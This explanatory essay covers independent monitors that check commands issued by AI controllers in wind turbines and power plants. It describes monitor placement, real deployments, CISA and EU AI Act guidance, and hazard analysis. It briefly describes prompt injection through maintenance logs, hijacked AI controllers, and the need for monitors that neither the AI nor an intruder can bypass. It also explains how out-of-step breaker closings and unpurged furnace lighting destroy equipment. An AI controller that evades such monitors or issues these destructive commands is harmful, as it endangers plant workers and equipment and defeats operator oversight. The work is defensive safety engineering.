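# Failsafe monitoring of AI-issued control commands in wind turbines and power plants

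## How commands reach the equipment in a wind farm or power plant

Wind farms and power plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Much of OT's work is holding the equipment to target values, called setpoints, such as a generator's output, a blade's angle, or the pressure in a steam line. A command is an instruction that changes a setpoint or the equipment directly, for example by opening a circuit breaker. People and conventional automation used to issue all commands, but learned models and language-model agents have begun to issue some, with or without a person approving each one. A model or agent that issues commands is called an AI controller.

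A command monitor is a separate component that checks each command from the AI controller before it reaches a valve, a breaker or a turbine blade, and can stop or replace the command. The monitor can be a small program with fixed rules, which engineers can read and test, whereas it is very hard to prove that a large learned model will never output a dangerous command. Whether such a program is enough depends on the systems between the control room and the equipment. An ordinary command such as "reduce output to 60%" passes through most of them.

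### From the control room to the turbine

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of this machinery. In each loop, a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and calculates a correction, and an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) acts on the process. Loops are nested, so the result of one becomes the setpoint of the loop below it, and they repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. Each layer therefore translates a command such as "Reduce output to 60%" into a setpoint for the next, and the command never reaches a turbine blade in its original form.

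A command starts in a control room, on a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system that collects data from remote sites and sends instructions back. At each site, the SCADA system communicates with a remote terminal unit (RTU), which relays measurements and carries out remote commands, or with a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators according to a stored program. In NIST's example, the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as needed.

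For a wind farm, this site is usually the substation where the farm joins the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes a typical substation as unstaffed, with an RTU, a local operator display, a link to the grid operator's SCADA system, and protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. A farm controller sits behind the substation. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame's *Wind Turbine Control* course describe its job as power management, which means starting, stopping, and coordinating the turbines.

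The farm controller has to determine what "60%" means in a command. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Curtailment and Reserves* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of reduction that a grid operator may ask for. A cap is a fixed limit on output. A margin keeps output a fixed number of megawatts below the power currently available from the wind, which leaves a reserve. For a 5 MW turbine in wind that would yield 4 MW, a cap at 60% of rated power and a margin of 1 MW both give 3 MW. If the wind then drops until only 2 MW is available, the capped turbine produces all 2 MW and has no reserve, while the turbine with the margin produces 1 MW. To check whether the output is correct, a monitor therefore needs both the commanded number and the kind of reduction it refers to.

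Next the farm controller divides the total into a setpoint for each turbine, as in the simulations of *Proportional dispatch and fairness in wind farm power tracking* (2026). Equal shares often don't work, because a turbine in another's wake, the slow and turbulent air behind a rotor, may be unable to reach its share. *A New Wind Farm Active Power Control Strategy to Boost Tracking Margins* (2023) proposes adjusting the setpoints continually so that this happens less often.

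### Inside the turbine

According to Nam's *Control System Design*, SCADA communicates with the turbine's supervisory controller, which switches the turbine between stand-by, start-up, power production and shutdown. Below this controller, fast feedback loops control the blade pitch and generator torque.

These two quantities do different jobs. The power that the rotor takes from the wind is

P = ½ρAv³C<sub>p</sub>,

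where ρ is the air density, A the area that the blades sweep, v the wind speed and C<sub>p</sub> the fraction that the rotor captures. Turning the blades about their long axis (pitching them) lowers C<sub>p</sub>, so less power enters. Generator torque, multiplied by rotational speed, sets how much power leaves. If more enters than leaves, the rotor speeds up. A controller that carried out "reduce output to 60%" in a strong wind by cutting torque alone would lower the electrical output, as ordered, and accelerate the rotor.

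Real controllers coordinate blade pitch and generator torque. In *Constrained Power Reference Control for Wind Turbines*, Zalkind, Nicotra and Pao (2021) simulate a 5 MW turbine whose power controller multiplies the generator's rated speed, 1,174 revolutions per minute, by a factor R, so an R of 0.6 would lower it to about 704. In lighter winds the controller also raises the minimum blade angle, which spills wind that the turbine would otherwise use. The pitch and torque loops then hold the new values. They note that a turbine can always reduce power this way but sometimes can't raise it above the rated value.

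The pitch drive turns the blades. Nam gives a typical pitch range of −3° to 90° for a multi-megawatt turbine and a typical maximum rate of 8° per second. At that rate, turning a blade from 0° to 90°, where it catches almost no wind, takes about 11 seconds.

Two other actuators, the yaw motor and the brake, normally play no part in this command. The yaw motor turns the housing into the wind, and the supervisory system runs it when the misalignment becomes significant, as *Wind Turbine Control Systems* describes. A farm controller may also misalign a turbine on purpose to steer its wake away from a neighbour, so an AI controller may sometimes set the yaw. The brake stops and holds the rotor, so a brake command during a request for 60% would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

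### The same command in a steam or gas plant

A power station is compact enough to use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a central supervisory controller sends setpoints to local controllers around the site. NIST notes that the DCS runs the plant but must communicate with the grid's SCADA system so that production matches what the transmission and distribution networks need.

In a steam plant, the DCS turns a 60% command into several coordinated changes. The valves that admit steam to the turbine close partway, and the torque on the shaft falls within seconds. The boiler responds more slowly because it holds a great deal of heat. Fuel, air and feedwater must all fall in step with the steam flow, or pressure builds up upstream of the valves. A gas turbine has no boiler between the fuel and the shaft, so its output falls quickly when the controller reduces the fuel flow.

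The generator breaker, the large switch between the generator and the grid, should stay closed while the generator is supplying power. If it opens at high load, the electrical load no longer holds back the shaft, but steam or hot gas keeps pushing it, so the machine accelerates until the valves shut. If an AI controller has access to both the breaker and the power setpoint, opening the breaker at the wrong moment leaves very little time for correction, while a wrong setpoint usually leaves some.

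### Control and protection, safety and security

The equipment described so far is control equipment, which adjusts operation to reach a target. A protection system, such as the relay in the substation, acts when measurements indicate danger, regardless of the controller's target. NIST observes that such devices usually carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. A protection system usually responds with a trip, an immediate automatic stop.

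The most formal kind of protection is the safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It is built to a stated level of reliability. Engineers traditionally kept the SIS physically and logically separate from normal control so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but weakens the separation.

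Control and protection are less clearly separated in a turbine. Zalkind and colleagues describe supervisory controllers that begin a shutdown when the generator runs too fast, and they set the threshold at 120% of rated speed, or 1,408 revolutions per minute. This shutdown protects the machine but belongs to the control layer, whereas a separate overspeed trip would be protection in the strict sense.

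A command monitor can stop harmful commands that existing protection systems catch late or not at all. Protection systems respond to measurements, so they act only when the process is near its limit, while a monitor can refuse the command that would have taken it there. An overspeed trip does nothing about a command that slowly wears out a gearbox, or one that cuts a healthy turbine to 60% when the grid is short of power. Trips also cost money, since a stopped turbine earns nothing. If the monitor fails but the protection systems still work, the plant is about as safe as it was before the monitor was added, so much of its safety may continue to depend on the older equipment.

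Safety and security are separate matters. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, uses "safety" to mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm to people or property. "Security" covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. A serious security failure can leave the physical process running. In an incident that CERT Polska investigated, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The grid operators lost communication with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. Equipment can therefore keep following its local settings after operators have lost the means to change them.

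### Where a monitor can sit

CISA classifies industrial systems using the Purdue model, a common scheme that places field devices at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems such as SCADA and DCS at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. A command from a language-model agent would therefore usually cross several boundaries between levels before reaching the equipment, and a designer could put a monitor at any of them.

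| Position | Information available | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the AI controller | The AI's inputs, stated reasons and full plan, often for many machines | Any command before it leaves the AI | Commands from other sources; current plant conditions, except as reported |
| At a network gateway | All messages that cross the boundary, whoever sent them | Messages to a site or a group of machines | Commands that start below the gateway; most of the physical context |
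| In the local controller | Fresh sensor readings and every setpoint for one machine | Setpoints outside the machine's limits | The combined effect on the farm or grid |
| At the actuator | The final demand and the actual position | Movement that is too far or too fast | The purpose of the movement |

If an AI controller sends "reduce output to 60%" to every wind farm in a region at the same moment, each local controller receives an acceptable setpoint. Only a higher-level monitor that receives the commands for all the farms can detect that the grid is about to lose two-fifths of its wind power. In the torque example, the local controller detects the problem first, because the rotor is accelerating while the command and the resulting output still look right from above. Commands are harder to judge at the actuator, where a blade turning quickly to 90° may be following a bad command or carrying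 out an emergency stop. A monitor that blocked an emergency stop would be worse than no monitor.

So no single monitor position covers everything. Two monitors may cover more than one does, but they add equipment to maintain and create more ways for a good command to be blocked.

### Why an AI command may be bad

CISA's list of risks supports a division into four causes, though the agency covers several others as well.

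Language models can produce plausible but false output, and an agent might send 6% where the operator wanted 60%, or address the wrong turbine. In CISA's view, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

The model may be outdated because the plant's owners have replaced parts or altered procedures since it was trained. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift.

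The measurements a controller receives may be wrong, and this is a particular problem in wind turbines. *A Tutorial on the Dynamics and Control of Wind Turbines* (Pao and Johnson, 2009) notes that commercial turbines carry few sensors. Rotor speed is typically the only measurement used in the basic feedback loops. The wind gauge sits on the housing behind or in front of the rotor, which disturbs the air being measured, and sensors commonly drift out of calibration.

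An attacker could hijack the AI by tampering with the model, its data or the software around it. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions placed in text it should treat only as data, such as a line in a maintenance log.

All four can produce exactly the same message. A monitor is useful here because it can check the command against the state of the plant without knowing what went wrong inside the AI. False input is the exception, because a monitor that reads the same faulty sensor will approve the same mistake.

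A person cannot approve every command, because some of the loops above run in milliseconds. CISA recommends limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and it warns that when an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### The argument for a monitor

The claim is that a simple, separate monitor can make an untrusted AI controller safe to use. If this is true, the plant will at worst run badly, even if the AI is wrong, out of date, given false data or under an attacker's control. The claim depends on five premises and may fail if any of them is false.

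1. **Engineers can specify bad commands in advance.** A list of forbidden values won't do, since 60% is harmless on one afternoon and harmful on another. The rules have to cover circumstances too.

2. **The monitor has the plant's true state in time.** With data 5 seconds old, a pitch drive at its typical maximum rate may already have moved a blade by 40°.

3. **A safe alternative exists when the monitor refuses.** The turbine in *Model predictive control strategy in waked wind farms for optimal fatigue loads* (2023) has a switch that takes its power reference either from a central command or from its own tracking of maximum power. Switching to the turbine's own tracking looks like a natural response to a suspect command. But if the grid operator had asked for 60% to relieve an overloaded line, it would push output back up at the wrong moment.

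4. **Neither the AI nor an intruder can bypass the monitor.** Every path to the actuator has to pass through it, including the maintenance connections, and nobody who controls the AI should be able to rewrite the monitor's rules.

5. **The state that the monitor falls back on is safe, and the equipment can get there.** Blades need several seconds to turn out of the wind even when the pitch drive works, and a boiler stays hot long after the fuel stops.

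## What AI controllers are allowed to command

How much a command monitor has to catch depends on what the AI controller is allowed to change. Controllers can have four levels of authority, and the wind farm's 60% command takes a different form at each level.

1. Advice to an operator: the AI recommends 60%, and a person decides whether to enter it.
2. Setpoints within fixed limits: the AI sends 60% itself. The local system accepts only values inside a range that engineers have set, and conventional control loops work out the blade angle and torque.
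3. Direct actuation: the AI sends the blade angle or valve position, with no conventional loop in between.
4. Changes to control logic: the AI edits the program that turns 60% into blade angles, which affects every later command.

Five deployments show how far plant owners have gone. Only one of them is in power stations, and there the AI only gives advice.

### Advice in coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2021) describes a system of the same name at four large coal-fired plants in China. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the highest score. Trial and error on a live boiler would be dangerous, so the developers trained it on one to two years of operating records and on a simulator built from those records. Combustion efficiency made up 80% of the score, and lower nitrogen oxide emissions made up the other 20%.

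The system covers about 100 control variables, such as the valves that feed air to the burner. The developers merged these variables into 30 to 50 actions. A screen in the control room shows each current value with the recommended value below it and marks large differences in red. The operator then decides whether to make the adjustment.

Safety limits enter only through the training. The developers attached a penalty to each breach of a limit on load, internal pressure or temperature, and looked for the control policy π that achieves the highest reward R(π) subject to

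C(π) ≤ l,

where C(π) is the expected total of the weighted penalties over time and l is a threshold. This is a condition on an average. A policy can satisfy it and still recommend a value that breaches the pressure limit on a particular afternoon, and the operator is the one who has to notice.

The developers tested the system by having operators follow its recommendations, usually for about an hour. The maximum rise in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points at one plant and from 0.51 to 0.65 at another. These gains would matter if they lasted, since Zhan and colleagues estimate that half a point saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the developers compared each unit only with its own state at the start of the test, so a change in the coal or the weather could account for part of the gain.

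An AI system that only advises operators may soon be given direct control. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a recommendation system for data-centre cooling in 2016. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) puts the energy savings in those cooling systems at around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work, and Google gave the AI direct control.

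### Setpoints in cooling systems

Google's 2018 system runs in the cloud. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and drops those it has low confidence in. It checks the best remaining actions against safety constraints defined by the operators, then sends them to the data centre. The local control system there checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

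This local check is the closest thing to a command monitor in the five deployments. It runs on site, outside the AI, and applies regardless of what has gone wrong in the cloud. The case shows that such a check is compatible with useful AI control, but not that it ever prevented harm, because Google has not said how often the check rejected a command.

Gasparik and colleagues report company figures in which savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. They also say that Google deliberately kept the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. The gap between 30% and the earlier 40% can't be used to measure how much the narrower range reduced savings, because the two figures may not share a baseline.

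*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in far more detail a later system, BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google tested with the building-controls company Trane. BCOOLER ran the chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, at a university and a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. At one site it could change 12 values every five minutes. Seven were setpoints with fixed ranges, such as 40 to 52°F for the water leaving a chiller. The other five set how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run, so BCOOLER also had some power to switch equipment on and off.

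BCOOLER chooses by elimination. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of values that satisfy 59 constraints on the commands themselves. Ten neural networks then predict the effect of each combination on energy use and on 24 measured quantities. A combination survives only if, for each quantity with an upper limit,

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ the spread among the ten networks, and u the limit. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F with a spread of 0.6°F. BCOOLER rejects the combination, because 45.2 is above the limit. From the survivors it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but less certain option in order to learn from it.

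BCOOLER can guarantee that it meets the 59 constraints on its commands, since it only has to compare numbers. It can keep measured quantities within their 24 limits only as far as its predictions are right. Likewise, a separate monitor could easily check that a setpoint lies between 40 and 52°F, but it would need a forecast to check that the building will stay cool enough.

Writing the constraints was also hard. Building managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the team discovered when the conventional controller took actions that BCOOLER wasn't allowed to take. If constraints for chillers need this much correction, engineers probably need a long period of trial and revision before they can specify bad commands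 in advance.

In one case, the cold-water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, measured by a sensor in the main pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F produced a main reading of 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy. A monitor that applied the 45°F limit to the chiller's setpoint would have blocked this good command. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same adjustment would have made the water too warm while every reading looked right.

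BCOOLER's energy results are better supported than those for the other systems. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The team compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, leaving out the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects could linger. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and met the limits on measured quantities about as often as the rule-based controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, though this makes little difference to monitoring, because a monitor receives only the commands.

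### Direct actuation in chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has let a reinforcement-learning controller move two valves on a butadiene distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan (*"A world's first" is now routine*). The valves have to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level without wasting steam. Conventional automation couldn't do this as the weather changed, so operators had adjusted both valves by hand.

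The AI gained authority in stages. It first learned on a simulator, then recommended valve settings that operators typed into the distributed control system (DCS), and finally controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. The company formally adopted it after almost a year of field testing. Yokogawa (2023), the vendor, reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. This is weaker evidence than the BCOOLER result because it compares the AI with the plant's earlier operation, whereas the BCOOLER test alternated days between the two kinds of control.

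During the 35 days, operators phoned one of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had the means to stop it but couldn't tell an unfamiliar good move from a bad one. A monitor has the same difficulty, and one that rejected every unusual command would lose some of the AI's benefit.

The fallback at Yokkaichi is weaker than it first appears because it depends on operators who can still run the column by hand. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they could simply stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation, and that the plant has separate safety instrumentation. But in normal operation, a person adjusts these two valves. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and this risk may grow the longer the AI works well.

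The most recent of the five deployments is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several AI agents there directly control acid gas removal, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The agents use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the one in Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Initial results show a 10% to 15% drop in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and a drop of about 5% in electricity use. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

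The Fadhili announcement makes the largest claim of the five, but it does not specify whether "direct control" means control of setpoints or of valve positions. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the control system lies between the agents and the equipment.

| System | Who or what can end AI control | Fallback | Reported result | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal, coal plants | Operators, by ignoring the advice | Existing semi-automatic control | Efficiency up 0.31 to 0.65 points at most in short tests (developers' figure) | How often operators rejected advice; long-term results |
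| Google data centres, 2018 | Operators, at any time | On-site rules | About 30% energy savings (company figure) | Values of the limits; number of refused commands |
| BCOOLER, two sites | Operators, developers or an automatic cut-off | Rule-based controller | 9% and 13% less energy (developers' figures) | How often the AI lost control |
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Plant staff | Operators working through the DCS | 40% less steam (vendor figure) | Limits on valve movement; any automatic cut-off |
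| Fadhili gas plant | Not published | Not published | 10% to 15% less steam and amine (initial vendor figures) | Operating limits; exact authority of the agents |

These cases apply only partly to turbines. Google's system and BCOOLER issue commands every five minutes, and BCOOLER has about a minute to make each decision. A monitor with that much time could check several sensors, run a forecast or even refer the decision to a person. A pitch drive acts within seconds, so a monitor that checks blade angles has to use fast, simple rules. The evidence is more relevant to an AI that sets a wind farm's power output every few minutes than to one that controls the blades.

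### Control logic and language-model agents

None of the five systems edits control logic, as far as their developers' descriptions show, and none uses a language model. But CISA expects vendors to sell "intelligent devices" with AI that can engineer and modify control.

Changes to control logic would be much harder for a monitor to check than setpoints. A monitor can compare a setpoint of 60% with a permitted range, but an edited program might behave normally for months and then open a valve too quickly the first time the grid frequency drops. To catch this, the monitor would have to work out what the program does in every condition. It would then no longer be simple, and the argument for using a monitor relies on its simplicity. A simple monitor could still refuse every logic change from an AI and leave such changes to engineers, who can test them before installation.

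A language model that stays on the business network can advise but cannot reach the equipment. An AI agent, which CISA defines as software that can make decisions and start actions by itself, can act on the equipment once someone gives it a connection and a login.

Language models are also harder to test because their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different outputs. An agent that sends a correct setpoint in a hundred trials could send a different one in the next under the same conditions. Checking each command is therefore more valuable than it would be for a controller with repeatable behaviour.

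An AI agent that drafts control programs for an engineer to install falls between giving advice and changing the control logic. Formally it only gives advice, but a long program takes much more work to review than a recommended value such as 60%, which a person can judge at a glance. An engineer who approves the program without doing that work has in effect let the AI change the logic.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

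CISA's joint guidance is the most direct official advice on what AI controllers should be allowed to command, though it is voluntary. The US National Security Agency's summary (NSA, 2025) advises owners to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance also advises limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for industrial timing. For AI that updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of operating state to determine when a person steps in.

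Of the five deployments, only DeepThermal has a person decide on every action. In the others, people supervise and can intervene, except that Yokogawa has published no override terms for Fadhili. The guidance lets the owner decide how much unattended control is acceptable, so two plants could both follow it and give their AI quite different powers.

The guidance also recommends defining thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. It gives no numbers, but Luo and colleagues describe two automatic triggers used with BCOOLER. The rule-based controller took over if BCOOLER breached a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any permitted action. Either side could also disconnect BCOOLER by hand, and afterwards Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

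The second trigger matters because an AI can fail by sending nothing. A monitor that only checks commands would not detect this failure, and the equipment would keep following old setpoints while conditions changed, so the monitor also needs a timer.

CISA also recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. If an AI controller shares an operator's login, investigators can't tell which of the two opened a breaker. The identity is also useful in real time, because the monitor may need to apply tighter limits to the AI than to a trained operator in an emergency. When an operator types in a value that an advisory system such as DeepThermal recommended, the control system may record only the operator's action, unless the plant also logs the advice.

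CISA also recommends designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and gives it no permanent access back into the OT network. An AI that only gives advice can work this way, but a cloud-based controller like Google's needs a return path for its commands, which an intruder could also use. The guidance allows for a broker between the AI's network and the OT network, which would be a natural place for a monitor.

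CISA also advises owners to plan how they would bypass or replace a failed AI, and to include AI failures in their incident response plans. It says that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology. There are therefore few suitable standards for certifying an AI controller in a power plant, which is another reason to rely on a simpler component for safety assurance.

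### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, but it may not apply to most AI controllers. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

An AI that adjusts a boiler to save coal performs no safety function, but its failure could endanger people, so the second half of the Act's definition of a safety component might cover it. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On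 this reading, an AI that only optimises output or fuel use would fall outside the high-risk rules, however much authority it had.

Under the narrower reading, the law could regulate a monitor that uses a learned model to evaluate commands more strictly than the AI controller it checks. Such a monitor would probably count as high-risk, because it exists to protect the plant. A monitor with fixed rules would probably not count as AI, since another recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

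Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This duty concerns the AI system, not the turbine it controls. A stop button is of little use without fallback control, because if an operator stops the AI halfway through a reduction to 60%, something else has to control the turbine.

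Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults. One way to achieve this is technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so the Act doesn't require a fail-safe plan in every case. Neither article requires a separate component that checks each command.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the listed uses, including electricity supply, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by separate EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

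## When a command is destructive

A command is destructive if it would cause damage or injury in the plant's present state. It counts as destructive even if a protection system would probably prevent the damage, because a monitor that left such commands to the protection system would add no protection of its own.

Invalid and inefficient commands need different handling from destructive ones. An invalid command, such as a blade angle of 400° or a setpoint for a turbine that doesn't exist, makes no sense in any state, so a monitor can reject it without sensor readings. An inefficient command wastes fuel or output but breaks nothing. A safety monitor should let it pass, since judging efficiency would take a model of the plant about as good as the AI's.

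Some commands do harm only when repeated. A rough connection to the grid twists a generator's shaft and uses up a little of the shaft's life. *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (IEEE PSRC, 2024), a guide from a working group of the engineering association IEEE, notes that this fatigue adds up even when no single event exceeds the torque limits. If each connection used 0.1% of the shaft's life, a thousand connections would wear it out, and a monitor that judged commands one at a time would approve them all. To prevent this, the monitor would need to keep a running count.

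### Three commands that depend on the plant's state

The command "Close the generator breaker" connects a generator to the grid. The grid's voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the connection is smooth only if the generator's voltage is in step with it. Otherwise, the grid forces the heavy rotor abruptly towards alignment, which strains the shaft.

"Open the fuel valve" is a normal command when lighting a boiler. But unburned fuel may have collected in the furnace during a shutdown or a failed lighting attempt, so fans first purge the furnace by blowing air through it. Without the purge, lighting the burner can cause an explosion.

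A command to turn a wind turbine's blades to the power-producing angle lets the rotor take power from the wind. If the generator has no load to hold the rotor back, the rotor keeps accelerating, and in a strong wind it can exceed its speed limit.

Each command has the same wording whether it is safe or destructive, so the monitor has to check the state of the plant. For the breaker it needs the voltages on both sides, and for the blades, the generator's load. The purge is harder to check because it is a past event, so the monitor has to record that it finished and cancel the record if the fans stop or fuel leaks in again.

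### Connecting a generator out of step

Engineers measure how far two voltages are out of step as an angle δ, where 0° is perfectly in step and 180° is exactly opposed. Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, estimate the peak torque on the generator, for normal and equal voltages, as

T ≈ (sin δ + 2 sin(δ/2)) / X,

where T is a multiple of the generator's rated torque and X is the combined reactance of the generator, transformer and grid, which limits the current. For the large hydroelectric generator they studied, at the Canadian utility BC Hydro, X was about 0.375. Closing the breaker at 10° gives 0.93 times the rated torque, which is no more than the machine carries at full power. The torque peaks at 120°, at about 6.9 times the rated value, and at 180° it is about 5.3 times.

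The standards that IEEE PSRC cites require generators to withstand a connection up to 10° out of step, with a frequency difference of up to 0.067 Hz and a generator voltage up to 5% above the grid's. At that frequency difference, the angle changes by about 24° every second, so a generator that is perfectly in step will be outside the 10° limit in less than half a second. An AI controller that sends commands every five minutes can't time a connection that precisely, so it can only request one and let a local device choose the moment.

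In March 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory showed what repeated out-of-step connections do to a 27-ton diesel generator, in a test for the US Department of Homeland Security that became known as Aurora. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) gives the generator's capacity as 3.8 MVA (a unit close to megawatts), though other accounts give 2.25 MW. A flexible rubber coupling joined the engine to the electrical generator and absorbed some of the shock between them.

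The test team used computer commands to open the breaker and then close it after the generator had drifted out of step. They did this several times, and each closing made the whole machine jump and shake. Pieces of the rubber coupling flew off first, and once the coupling had failed, the engine broke apart and threw parts as far as 80 feet. When engineers took the generator apart, they also found signs of overheating. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, attributes the damage to the high mechanical stress of repeated out-of-step closings.

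*Aurora*, Waltman's article based on documents that the department later released, reports that the test took almost a year to plan and lasted three minutes. That time included pauses for the team to assess the damage. Engineers can badly underestimate the severity of a hazard they already know about. Those involved in the test knew that out-of-step connection was dangerous and had modelled the test for weeks, yet a book extract published by Gizmodo describes their surprise at its violence.

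Aurora involved one fairly small machine, but power stations have had similar damage. The IEEE PSRC reports that an out-of-step connection in December 2020 damaged the rotor of an 800 MVA steam turbine generator. The outage lasted 98 days and cost about $16 million.

The standard defence is a synchronism-check relay. It compares the voltage, frequency and phase angle on the two sides of an open breaker, and blocks the closing signal unless all three differences are within limits. Engineers call a condition that must be true before an action may start a permissive. The relay is a good model for a command monitor because it applies a few fixed limits regardless of who sent the command or why.

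GE Digital Energy note that the breaker in the Aurora test operated without a synchronism check, on the assumption that an attacker had disabled it, so the test does not show that this defence fails. *Misconceptions about Aurora*, an article in the trade publication Control Global, nevertheless claims that a synchronism-check relay would not protect against such an attack. It argues that special hardware is necessary because existing protection, if set tightly enough to help, would trip too often in normal operation. Frequent tripping is a good reason not to rely on protection that acts after the breaker has moved, but it doesn't explain how an out-of-step command would pass a working synchronism check.

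A check covers only the breaker it controls and works only while nobody can alter or disable it. IEEE PSRC therefore advises owners to restrict access to the protection and control designs and to remove external connections that the equipment doesn't need.

### How engineers list destructive commands

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people who know the plant work through its design section by section. They combine a quantity such as fuel flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "early". For each resulting deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, and what would prevent the harm. "Early fuel flow", for example, leads them to consider fuel entering the furnace before it has been purged. The method suits physical processes, but a team that considers one deviation at a time can miss deviations that are harmful in combination.

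System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control loops and examine how each command could produce a hazard. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

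- Nobody gives it when the situation requires it.
- Someone gives it in a state where it does harm.
- It comes too early or too late.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

For each unsafe command, the analysts work out what could cause it and write a requirement to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues note that STPA covers design errors, human decisions and interactions between components, as well as broken parts. STPA therefore suits AI, because a learned controller can send a destructive command even when every component works as designed.

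### The analysis for one blade command

The command "pitch blades to the power-producing angle" shows how the method produces rules. The losses to prevent are injury and the destruction of the turbine. Three hazards could cause these losses: the rotor exceeds its speed limit, the wind loads exceed the strength of the structure, or the rotor moves while someone is working in the hub.

| How the command goes wrong | Possible result | Rule for the monitor |
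|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The turbine stands idle while the grid is short of power | If no command arrives within a set time, hand over to fallback control |
| Given in the wrong state | Overspeed with no load; overload in a storm; injury to a technician | Refuse unless the generator can take load, the wind is within limits and the maintenance lock is off |
| Wrong time | The blades turn before the generator is ready, or a delayed message arrives after it has disconnected | Enforce the start-up order and discard old messages |
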